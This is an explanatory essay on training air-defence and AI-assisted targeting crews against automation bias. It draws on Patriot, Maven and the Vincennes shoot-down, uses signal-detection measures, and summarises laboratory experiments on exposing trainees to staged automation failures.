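# Training weapons operators against automation bias

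## Automation bias and the weapons operator's task

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, a pilot may follow the flight computer without checking the other instruments. An air-defence soldier who relies on automation in the same way may kill civilians or mistakenly attack their own or allied forces (fratricide). Armed forces try to prevent this partly through training, and what the training must achieve depends on the operator's task.

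### The operator as supervisor

In older air-defence systems, soldiers did most of the perceiving and deciding. Machines have since taken over much of that work, and the operator has become a supervisor, as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), a US Army Research Laboratory report. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the process, and a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. The operator gets information from the computer and gives it instructions, and no longer works the radar or the missile directly.

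Hawley and colleagues point out that designers automate a task because they think the machine will do it better than people can, but then rely on a person to overrule the machine when it is wrong. This works only if the person can recognize the machine's errors.

The best-documented example is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which entered service in 1984. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist. Patriot's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The crew adds what it knows from outside the system, judges whether the object is hostile and applies the rules of engagement. Patriot fires only if a person authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless a person stops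 it in automatic mode. Operators can also abort a missile already in flight.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the semi-automatic mode management by consent and the automatic mode management by exception, and note that consent is slower but leaves more of the thinking to people. An inattentive operator in automatic mode approves the shot by doing nothing, whereas semi-automatic mode requires the operator to act before the system fires.

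The control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system whose computers would have controlled the interception of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and misclassification is more likely, and Hawley reports that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode at all. Ballistic missiles gave crews a reason to use it, because they leave little time to respond. The MIT slides give flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for the Al Samoud, and a crew can respond only in the time left after the radar detects the missile. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi missiles.

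Most of the time, operators have nothing to shoot at. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator has to stay alert through the boredom and then, within that minute, understand the situation well enough to overrule a computer. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. He also argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. If he is right, the operating mode does not determine how much human judgement goes into a shot, because a crew in semi-automatic mode that authorises whatever the computer proposes adds little more than a delay.

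### Approving targets that software proposes

In a newer job, people work with a decision aid, a system that diagnoses, classifies or recommends and leaves acceptance to a person. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early version of this job at an Army base in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers in the command post to confirm the choice. After they looked and agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

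The US military now does this kind of work with the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven merges data from more than 150 kinds of sensor into a single picture of the battlefield, nominates targets and finds nearby weapons that could hit them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that, with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did the targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

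The pace has also risen. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) counted more than 2,000 targets after about a week. A thousand strikes in a day averages about one every 86 seconds across the whole force. We can't tell from this average how long any one person spent on a target, since many people work in parallel and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before. Still, it gives an idea of the pressure on whoever has to approve them.

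In a March 2026 video reported by DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. But witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

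A Patriot crew has minutes or less to judge a single urgent track. A targeting cell may have longer for each target, but it has a queue of them, and software produces the merged picture on its screen. To check that picture independently, an operator has to go back to the images and reports behind it, which takes time that the system was bought to save.

An attack can follow closely on a detection by software. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The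 case does not prove automation bias, which would require knowing what the commander checked before the attack and whether a check could have revealed who was in the vehicle.

### Two errors and the habits behind them

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. A Patriot crew made one in 2003, when the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and the crew shot it down. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose the software fails to mark an approaching cruise missile as a threat, although the display shows its speed and heading. A crew that waits for an alarm and lets the missile through has made an omission error.

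In automatic mode, a commission error can look like an omission error, because a crew can follow a wrong recommendation to fire without touching anything. It is still a commission error because the crew allowed the system to act on that recommendation.

Two further terms describe how people come to make these errors. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and it shows in what operators look at. Over-trust is relying on a system more than its performance in the situation justifies, and it shows in what operators are willing to leave to the machine. Either can occur without the other. One operator may overrate the software but still run every check because the sergeant insists. Another may know that the software makes mistakes but skip the checks because other tasks need doing.

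The words "in the situation" matter in the definition of over-trust because the same degree of reliance on Patriot's automatic mode may be right against a salvo of ballistic missiles and wrong in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley also warns that operators who under-trust the automation and hold it back during a mass missile attack can be overwhelmed.

The most influential explanation of these habits is about attention. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap, with attention central to each. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

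A Patriot operator has to follow tracks, watch equipment indicators and answer orders, while a computer classifies the tracks. If the computer has been right every time so far, the operator's attention would tend to shift to the work that isn't automated. This does no harm while the classifications are correct, and the other work probably goes better for it. But the operator gets no signal that they have stopped checking the classifications, so their attention is still on other work when the automation fails.

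Good automation can therefore be more dangerous in this respect than mediocre automation, which keeps people on their guard. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, argued in 2002 that the more reliable the automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. Patriot and Maven both offer operators ready-made decisions, and the same researchers found that operators examined the underlying information less carefully when automation did this.

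Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Using an experienced operator or adding a second one therefore doesn't guarantee protection against it. The attention account also makes it doubtful that a warning will help much, since an operator can believe the warning and still be looking at something else at the critical moment.

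### What the training is for

Hawley and colleagues give a definition of "positive human control" that serves as a goal. They use the term to mean that decisions to shoot or not to shoot rest on "conscious problem solving and discernment" and not on automation bias, which they describe as uncritically accepting the system's recommendation.

This demanding standard covers the decision to hold fire as well as the decision to fire, so a crew that rejects everything the computer proposes fails it, as does a crew that accepts everything. It also covers how the crew reaches the decision, so a crew that approves a recommendation without thinking has not exercised positive human control, even if the recommendation was correct. Practice has often fallen well short of this standard. The phrase "positive human control" also appears in the rules that govern automated weapons, but Hawley wrote in 2017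 that nobody had ever clearly defined it, and that officials would declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

A combat unit needs more from training than a good score on the last day of a course. The effect must also carry over to failures, tasks or conditions other than those in the classroom (transfer), and it must last (retention), because the failure that matters may come months later.

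Training is one of several remedies and may not be the strongest. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The alternatives change the operator's surroundings instead. Engineers can redesign the display, for example to make the evidence behind a recommendation easier to reach. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, which suggests that training cannot fully make up for a bad display. Commanders can change the procedure. After the 2003 shoot-downs, the Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot engagements, and it still held it in 2017. Commanders can also put more people on the task or keep crews in the job for longer.

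These remedies can work together, but anyone who wants to know what training does has to study it separately. If a unit gets a new display and a new course in the same year and then makes fewer errors, nobody can say which change reduced them. Training does have a practical advantage, because an instructor can change next month's exercise, while a crew that finds a fault in its display may wait years for a new one. Hawley describes how the Pentagon fixes the requirements for a weapon at the start and then moves step by step to fielding, with little chance to turn back.

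Researchers and armed forces have tried four kinds of training against automation bias. Failure exposure makes the automation fail during training, so that trainees experience what happens when they do not check it. Verification drills have operators practise checking a recommendation against other information before they act on it. Instruction in how the automation works teaches operators where its classifications come from and in which conditions they tend to be wrong. Regular practice without the automation maintains the skills operators need to make their own judgements and to take over when it fails.

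## How to tell better judgement from mere suspicion

Any of these kinds of training could lead operators to reject more of the computer's wrong recommendations. They might do so because they have become better at spotting errors, or only because they now reject more recommendations, right or wrong.

Training should aim for calibrated reliance, accepting a system's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a similar definition, in which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An operator who notices that a classification looks odd but approves it anyway meets only the first condition. Training can also make operators too suspicious and produce algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice.

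### Four measures and what each one misses

It is easiest to measure how much operators say they trust the system. In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens distinguishes trust, an attitude, from dependence, a behaviour, and reports that the correlation between them is often low. People use automation they distrust when overloaded or when a supervisor insists, and they ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves. A course could therefore make soldiers more sceptical on a questionnaire without changing how they use the system.

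Researchers can instead record what operators check, for example which data they open before approving a target. This is a more direct measure of the habit that training is meant to change. But an operator can open the radar data and misread it, or click through it as a formality. Checking also takes time, so more of it isn't always better.

Counting an operator's errors when the automation fails is a more direct measure, and those errors are what matters to the pilot of a misclassified aircraft. But this count leaves out the cases where the automation is right, so an operator who rejects all its advice gets a perfect score. Counting rejections of correct advice covers those cases, but an operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score on that measure.

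A study therefore needs to measure both errors: failing to use correct advice and following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

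Signal detection theory uses the two error counts to estimate separately how well an operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones and how readily the operator rejects recommendations in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

Suppose each recommendation leaves the operator with some doubt. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the amounts overlap because some wrong ones look convincing and some right ones look odd. The operator rejects a recommendation when the doubt exceeds a threshold. Training can move the two averages further apart, which improves judgement, or it can lower the threshold, which only makes the operator more suspicious.

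Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and F the share of right ones that the operator rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

and the threshold for rejecting is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If it is zero, the operator rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. The measure c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the averages. An operator with a high c needs a lot of doubt before rejecting a recommendation, while one with a negative c rejects readily. As a convenient approximation, the formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong recommendations.

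In an invented example, an operator receives 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, takes either Course A or Course B, and then receives another 1,000 of the same kind.

| | Wrong ones rejected (of 20) | Right ones rejected (of 980) | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| After Course A | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| After Course B | 10 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

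Both courses raise the number of wrong recommendations that the operator stops from 2 to 10, so an evaluation of automation failures alone would show no difference between them. But only Course A improves judgement. An operator who kept the original d' of 1.0 and lowered the threshold until they caught half the wrong recommendations would also refuse about 147 right ones. Course B's operator does slightly worse than that, although with only 20 wrong recommendations the drop in d' from 1.0 to 0.8 could easily be chance.

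The value of c falls after Course A too, because the midpoint has moved, even though the operator refuses right recommendations no more often than before. So c can be interpreted only alongside d' and F.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Course A's operator decides correctly 98% of the time, but so would someone who accepted all 1,000 recommendations without checking them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI assistance, which often reports accuracy and agreement with the AI and so misses shifts in the threshold.

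*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a result similar to Course B's from a real experiment. In it, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The experiment tested three ways of presenting the advice more cautiously, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain passages. These reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people even became more confident after choosing wrongly. The experiment tested changes to the display rather than training, and the participants were not soldiers, but it shows that over-reliance can fall without judgement improving.

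Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people were weak at telling correct AI advice from wrong advice. The ten datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions by people ranging from dermatologists to paid online volunteers. When people's own first answer differed from the AI's, they rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the correct advice. Together these rates give a d' of only about 0.4, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how well people judged the advice.

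### What 200 refusals could cost

An operator who takes Course B follows eight fewer wrong recommendations than one with no training, but refuses 190 more correct ones. The course is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than about 24 times as much harm as refusing a correct one. That could well be true on a quiet patrol near airliner routes, where a refusal may lead to nothing worse than a second look and a mistaken shot could kill hundreds of people.

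Refusing a correct recommendation can do more harm under missile attack. Course B's operator, who refuses one in five correct recommendations, would refuse to engage about six missiles in a salvo of 30. The crew might be able to reverse some of those refusals, but reconsidering one missile leaves less time for the next. Missiles that get through could hit the battery itself, or the troops or city it protects.

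Many studies of AI advice concern people who can safely be cautious about it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), for example, treats over-reliance as the more serious fault because a community health worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on her training, supervisors and peers. An air-defence crew may have no fallback. As Wickens notes, under-trust can also lead people to ignore a system or turn it off, and they then miss its correct warnings as well as its false ones.

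System failures during training could easily push operators too far in this direction. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that failures, especially the first one, can greatly reduce trust. The right threshold also depends on how good the people are compared with the machine. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right 87% of the time about whether hotel reviews were fake, while people alone were right 51% of the time, so those people would have done better by accepting more of the AI's advice.

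### Why rare failures are hard to study

Suppose an army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a trained operator follows fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations. An operator who follows exactly 5% of them would have a 0.95^n chance of rejecting n in a row, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. The trained operator therefore has to face at least 59 wrong recommendations and reject them all. If the operator follows one, the test needs at least 93.

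Most experiments give each person between one and three failures. These are very weak evidence about an individual, since even an operator who follows 63% of wrong recommendations in the long run has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Having so few failures also makes d' hard to calculate for one person, because z has no finite value when the share of failures caught is 0 or 1.

Adding more failures creates other problems. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, it takes 3,000 recommendations to produce 60 failures, or 50 hours at one a minute. Researchers could raise the failure rate to 20% and finish in five hours, but people watch unreliable automation more closely, so the experiment would no longer test how they behave when the machine is nearly always right. Wickens gives the example of a 0.1% failure rate, at which the typical user never encounters a failure. Researchers can also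 measure each participant's response to a first failure only once.

Researchers usually solve this by pooling many people. Testing 60 people on one automation failure each can show how often the group makes errors, but not which members are reliable. To compare two courses with one failure per person, researchers need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 50% to 25%. Estimating F is much easier because any realistic experiment contains plenty of right recommendations, so researchers have little excuse for leaving it out.

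Since such tests are expensive, an organisation may prefer to confirm that its operators have attended a course. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss this problem for European AI law in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist can record that someone has heard about automation bias, but Langer and colleagues warn that it may not show whether that person's oversight works.

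### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles to them. CSET presents the case as harm from a bias against automation, in contrast to the Patriot shoot-downs. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), for which investigators compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

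According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, and the system held only a civilian transponder code for it. But the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The F-14 label came from an operator who picked up a brief military transponder signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. Another crew member then called out falling altitudes, although his own screen would have shown them rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which someone who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that expectation.

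The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive.

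The case is hard to count in the share F, because the crew did not refuse a correct recommendation. CSET writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised that Aegis could identify aircraft types, which remained a matter for human judgement. The system supplied correct data, and the crew misread it or did not look at it.

Cox (2018), a US Navy historian, explains the altitude reports differently in *The Fog of War*. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending elsewhere. The captain asked about the old number, and the answer he got was accurate but described the jet. The official investigators did not adopt this explanation, and suggested instead that the crew member had confused range with altitude on his display.

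On either account, teaching the crew to be more suspicious of automation would not have helped, and might have given them another reason to believe their colleagues over their screens. They needed to notice that the spoken reports and the display disagreed, and to work out which was right. Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft correctly, though he had no gunboats to fight. He saw a steady climb and no fighter radar emissions, and concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his.

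## Letting trainees experience automation failures

Failure exposure lets a crew experience the software's mistakes in a simulator. In training for Patriot crews, for example, the simulator would label a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew might shoot it down, and the instructor would then tell them that the jet was friendly. The easiest way to teach a crew that its software makes mistakes is to tell them, perhaps with a slide stating that the system sometimes misclassifies friendly aircraft.

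Warnings have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people sorted pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease, with suggestions from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the right answer depended only on which colour was more common. In the first experiment, with 175 students, people were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. In the third, people who had been warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who sorted the samples alone.

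Weapons crews usually can't choose to work without the software, so it matters whether experiencing a failure adds anything to a warning. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives a reason to expect that it does. Each correct recommendation raises an operator's trust a little, and the operator puts slightly less effort into checking the next one. Skipping checks does no harm while the automation is right, which encourages the operator to skip more. A failure lowers trust much more than a correct recommendation raises it, so even one can make the operator start checking again. Failure exposure aims to produce this drop in trust during training, before months of correct recommendations have weakened the habit of checking.

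### A simulated spacecraft

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the idea with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The life-support system normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and a decision aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. The participant then decides whether to accept the diagnosis.

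Participants can check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading appears only when they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can log what they looked at and when. Verifying a diagnosis usually takes two to four readings. Meanwhile, participants must also record a carbon dioxide value every minute and click on a connection symbol as soon as it appears. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when other tasks competed with checking for attention, as these do.

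The task has the same structure as approving targets. Software detects something, identifies it and proposes a response, and a person can take extra time to check the proposal. However, the participants were engineering students, and no lives were at stake. They also got quick feedback, because the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair.

All participants first spent about four hours learning to find faults by hand, and in the 2010 experiment they had to pass a test before continuing. So when they later followed wrong advice, it was probably not because they couldn't diagnose the fault themselves. The researchers also warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it, so the experiments compare a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures.

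### False diagnoses and missed faults

In their early work with the simulation, the Berlin researchers had the aid give some trainees false diagnoses during practice. According to the summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), these trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received the warning.

The result for checking is firm, but it is less clear that trainees exposed to failures made fewer errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of the participants in this early work followed a false diagnosis when one came up in the test. That is five of 24 people, too few to settle whether exposure prevented any errors.

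Bahner and colleagues then tested the other kind of failure, in which the aid raises no alarm. They trained 24 students on ten faults over three 20-minute units. For half the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each unit the experimenter told them how well they had done, so that nobody could overlook a miss. For the other half, the aid reported and diagnosed every fault correctly. The researchers later dropped one student who had not followed the procedure.

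The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. In the two minutes before each of these faults, when everything looked normal, the exposed students called up about 19 readings a minute and the others about 14.

The aid raised no alarm at the tenth fault. Eight of the ten people (80%) who had received only the warning failed to respond before conditions in the cabin became critical, compared with two of the eleven (18.2%) in the exposed group. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the groups were so small that the true error rate after exposure could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

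Soon afterwards, the aid also missed the thirteenth fault. This time 22.2% of the warned group failed to respond. The figure for the exposed group was again 18.2%, so its advantage had almost disappeared.

At the fourteenth and last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a false diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, split almost evenly between the two groups. By then the aid had missed two faults for students in the warned group and four for those in the exposed group, so even repeated failures had not made most students careful enough about its diagnoses.

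The students who caught the false diagnosis had been more thorough even when the aid was working perfectly. During the first nine faults, they looked at 89% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, compared with 49% for the students who later followed the false one.

### One early failure and 88 students

Reichenbach and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 88 students, in which the practised failure matched the tested one. Half of the students got a false diagnosis at the first fault of their working session. Everyone then received a run of correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. In this version the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis, which makes the student's role similar to authorising a shot.

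Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier automation failure (20.4%) followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is barely statistically significant. It would not have been significant if one more student in the group that experienced a failure had made the error and one fewer in the other group, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

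Manzey and colleagues appear to have published the same experiment again in 2012, with the same 65 men and 23 women and the same table of errors, so the two publications should count as one study.

The researchers also varied the number of consecutive correct diagnoses, expecting students to be less careful after 20 than after five. The results did not support this. Among students who had not experienced an earlier failure, six of 22 followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones and three of 22 after 20. Among students who had, none followed it after five and two did after 20. The samples were too small to reveal a small effect in either direction.

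Other measures also leave it unclear whether checking gradually declines. Students without an early failure came to trust the aid more as it kept being right, but they went on checking 92.0% of the readings they needed, with no significant fall over two hours. In a separate experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues found that people looked at fewer readings over time, mostly dropping those that were useful but not essential. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than carelessness.

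Students who experienced an automation failure at the start checked 97.4% of the readings they needed. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high even after their trust recovered. An instructor who measured only trust, using a questionnaire, would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to compress into a few hours what normally develops over months and years. If complacency takes months to set in, the Berlin students may never have become as complacent as an operator who has watched a system work correctly for a year. Exposure to failures would then have to correct more complacency in a real unit than in the laboratory, and nobody can tell from these experiments whether one failure would be enough.

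We can't calculate d' to tell whether exposure improved the students' judgement or only made them more suspicious, because neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected correct diagnoses. There are still signs of better judgement. The exposed students looked at more evidence, and in AutoCAMS the evidence always clearly contradicts a false diagnosis, so students who check properly don't need to guess. The extra checking didn't take measurably longer, but a check in AutoCAMS takes only a few clicks, while an analyst may have to find and read an intelligence report.

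More checking does not prevent every error. Five of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to check it. This problem matters more for verification drills.

### Protection against the failure that people practised

Students who encountered false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid reported nothing wrong. Students who encountered faults the aid missed did watch more closely during those quiet periods, but checked diagnoses no better than anyone else. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) similarly distinguish a first failure in which the aid gives incorrect advice from one in which it gives none.

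Bahner and colleagues consider it partly good that operators who have found the alarm unreliable still trust the diagnoses. The alarm's failures give them no particular reason to doubt the diagnoses, and calibrated reliance requires judging each function separately. But this makes a short course hard to design, because practice with one failure leaves operators vulnerable to the others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of the automation and the ways each can fail.

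The evidence for this is not conclusive. With 23 students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit for the untrained kind of failure. An earlier study by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues cite, found that distrust did spread from one function of a system to others. Both groups had also encountered missed faults on the job before the false diagnosis, which would have made any effect of training harder to detect. But three quarters of the students still followed the false diagnosis, so even if distrust spread, it did not spread far enough to protect them.

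Vicente and Matute found that it made no significant difference whether their AI wrongly reported the disease or wrongly ruled it out. This is compatible with the Berlin results because their AI made an explicit suggestion about every sample. When it missed a case, people saw the word "negative" and could disagree with it. Berlin students whose aid missed a fault saw no message and had to look for the fault unprompted. For a targeting aid, the equivalent would be the difference between a vehicle labelled "civilian" and a vehicle with no label.

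The experiments also don't show how narrow a "kind" of failure is. They distinguished alarm failures from diagnosis failures, but did not test whether practising on a lorry mislabelled as a missile launcher makes someone better at noticing a school mislabelled as a barracks. If practice protects only against errors that specific, no syllabus could cover all the errors an operator might face.

### Learning from the first real failure

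In the 2008 experiment, the warned students caught up with the exposed ones after a single missed fault during the work. They probably did not improve just because the thirteenth fault was easier to notice, since the exposed group's error rate was the same for both faults. In the 2010 experiment, the failure that protected students also happened during the working session, not in the training before it. The groups were small, but these results suggest that students learn as much from the first failure on the job as from one in training.

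This might be an argument against the training in a process plant with good safety margins, but it is an argument for training weapons operators, because the first automation failure they experience can kill people. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 probably learned not to take an anti-radiation missile label on trust, but only after the two men in the aircraft had been killed.

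If 100 crews each met one false recommendation to fire, and the percentages from the 2010 experiment applied to them, about 20 would follow it if they were untrained, compared with four or five if they had experienced such a failure in a simulator. Nobody has shown that the percentages apply to soldiers. The example only illustrates that the benefit would come at the first real failure each crew meets. After that, the untrained crews would have learned the same thing from a real failure, with far worse consequences.

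Operators may also learn less from real failures than the Berlin students did from laboratory ones. The students could see that a repair had not worked. A targeting cell may get no such signal, especially if nobody visits the site of the attack or if the military does not believe the only witnesses, as with the survivor of the vehicle strike during the al-Baghdadi raid. Whatever the truth of that case, a unit that does not accept that it failed will not learn from the failure.

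Even when an automation failure is undisputed, only the crew on duty experiences it. Other crews hear about it in a briefing, as a warning. In a simulator, every crew can experience a failure and find out immediately what they did.

### Choosing failures for a target classifier

A targeting system has more functions than the Berlin aid, and each can fail differently. The table gives an invented example of a failure in each of five functions, with the evidence that could reveal it.

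| Function | Failure to stage | Evidence that trainees could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | No marker on a missile launcher | The image itself |
| Classifying objects | A friendly jet labelled as an anti-radiation missile | Speed, height and planned flights |
| Merging reports from several sensors | Two different vehicles shown as one | Times and positions in the original reports |
| Keeping target lists current | A barracks that now houses families | The date and content of the latest image |
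| Matching weapons to targets | A bomb whose blast would reach a clinic next door | A map and the weapon's blast radius |

The last column matters as much as the others because trainees can learn to catch a failure only if the available evidence can reveal it. In AutoCAMS, students could always discover that the aid was wrong by checking the right readings. If instructors stage a failure that trainees have no way to detect, trainees can learn only to refuse more recommendations, like the operator who took Course B. Some real failures can't be detected from the available evidence either, and better data or a stricter rule for firing would do more about them than training.

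A course cannot include every failure, so it makes sense to start with those that could kill many people and that an attentive operator could catch, even if they are rare. Records of past failures are the obvious source, but they include only failures that somebody noticed, and they can go out of date. When developers retrain a classifier on new images, it may stop making its old mistakes and start making others. Crews who have practised on the old ones could then be watching for the wrong mistakes.

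A classifier may also fail on pictures that people find easy. Seeing these errors could destroy trainees' confidence in the system, which would be a reason to leave them out of a course. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar effect with 577 American adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid to use the tool on new tasks, each of which paid 50 cents if it succeeded.

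People bid less the more errors they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. On this evidence, instructors needn't avoid showing failures on easy tasks. But they should be careful about how many failures they stage, because each extra one could make trainees less willing to use the system. The experiment measured what people would pay for the tool, not whether they could catch its errors. It also had no group that saw a flawless tool, so it can't show how much the first error matters.

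A better test of a course would be whether trainees have learned where the system goes wrong. The 2025 paper *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* proposes measuring whether people can predict a language model's errors, instead of how accurate they are when working with it. After an exercise, an instructor could show trainees new images and ask which ones they expect the classifier to get wrong. Trainees who have only become more suspicious of the classifier would name too many images.

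### When crews expect the surprise

Staged failures can become predictable. If every annual exercise includes one misclassified aircraft, usually in the last hour, crews will hear about it from colleagues and watch for it. They may then do well in the exercise but still not check the system's classifications on an ordinary night, because they have learned when instructors stage failures but not how often the system fails on its own.

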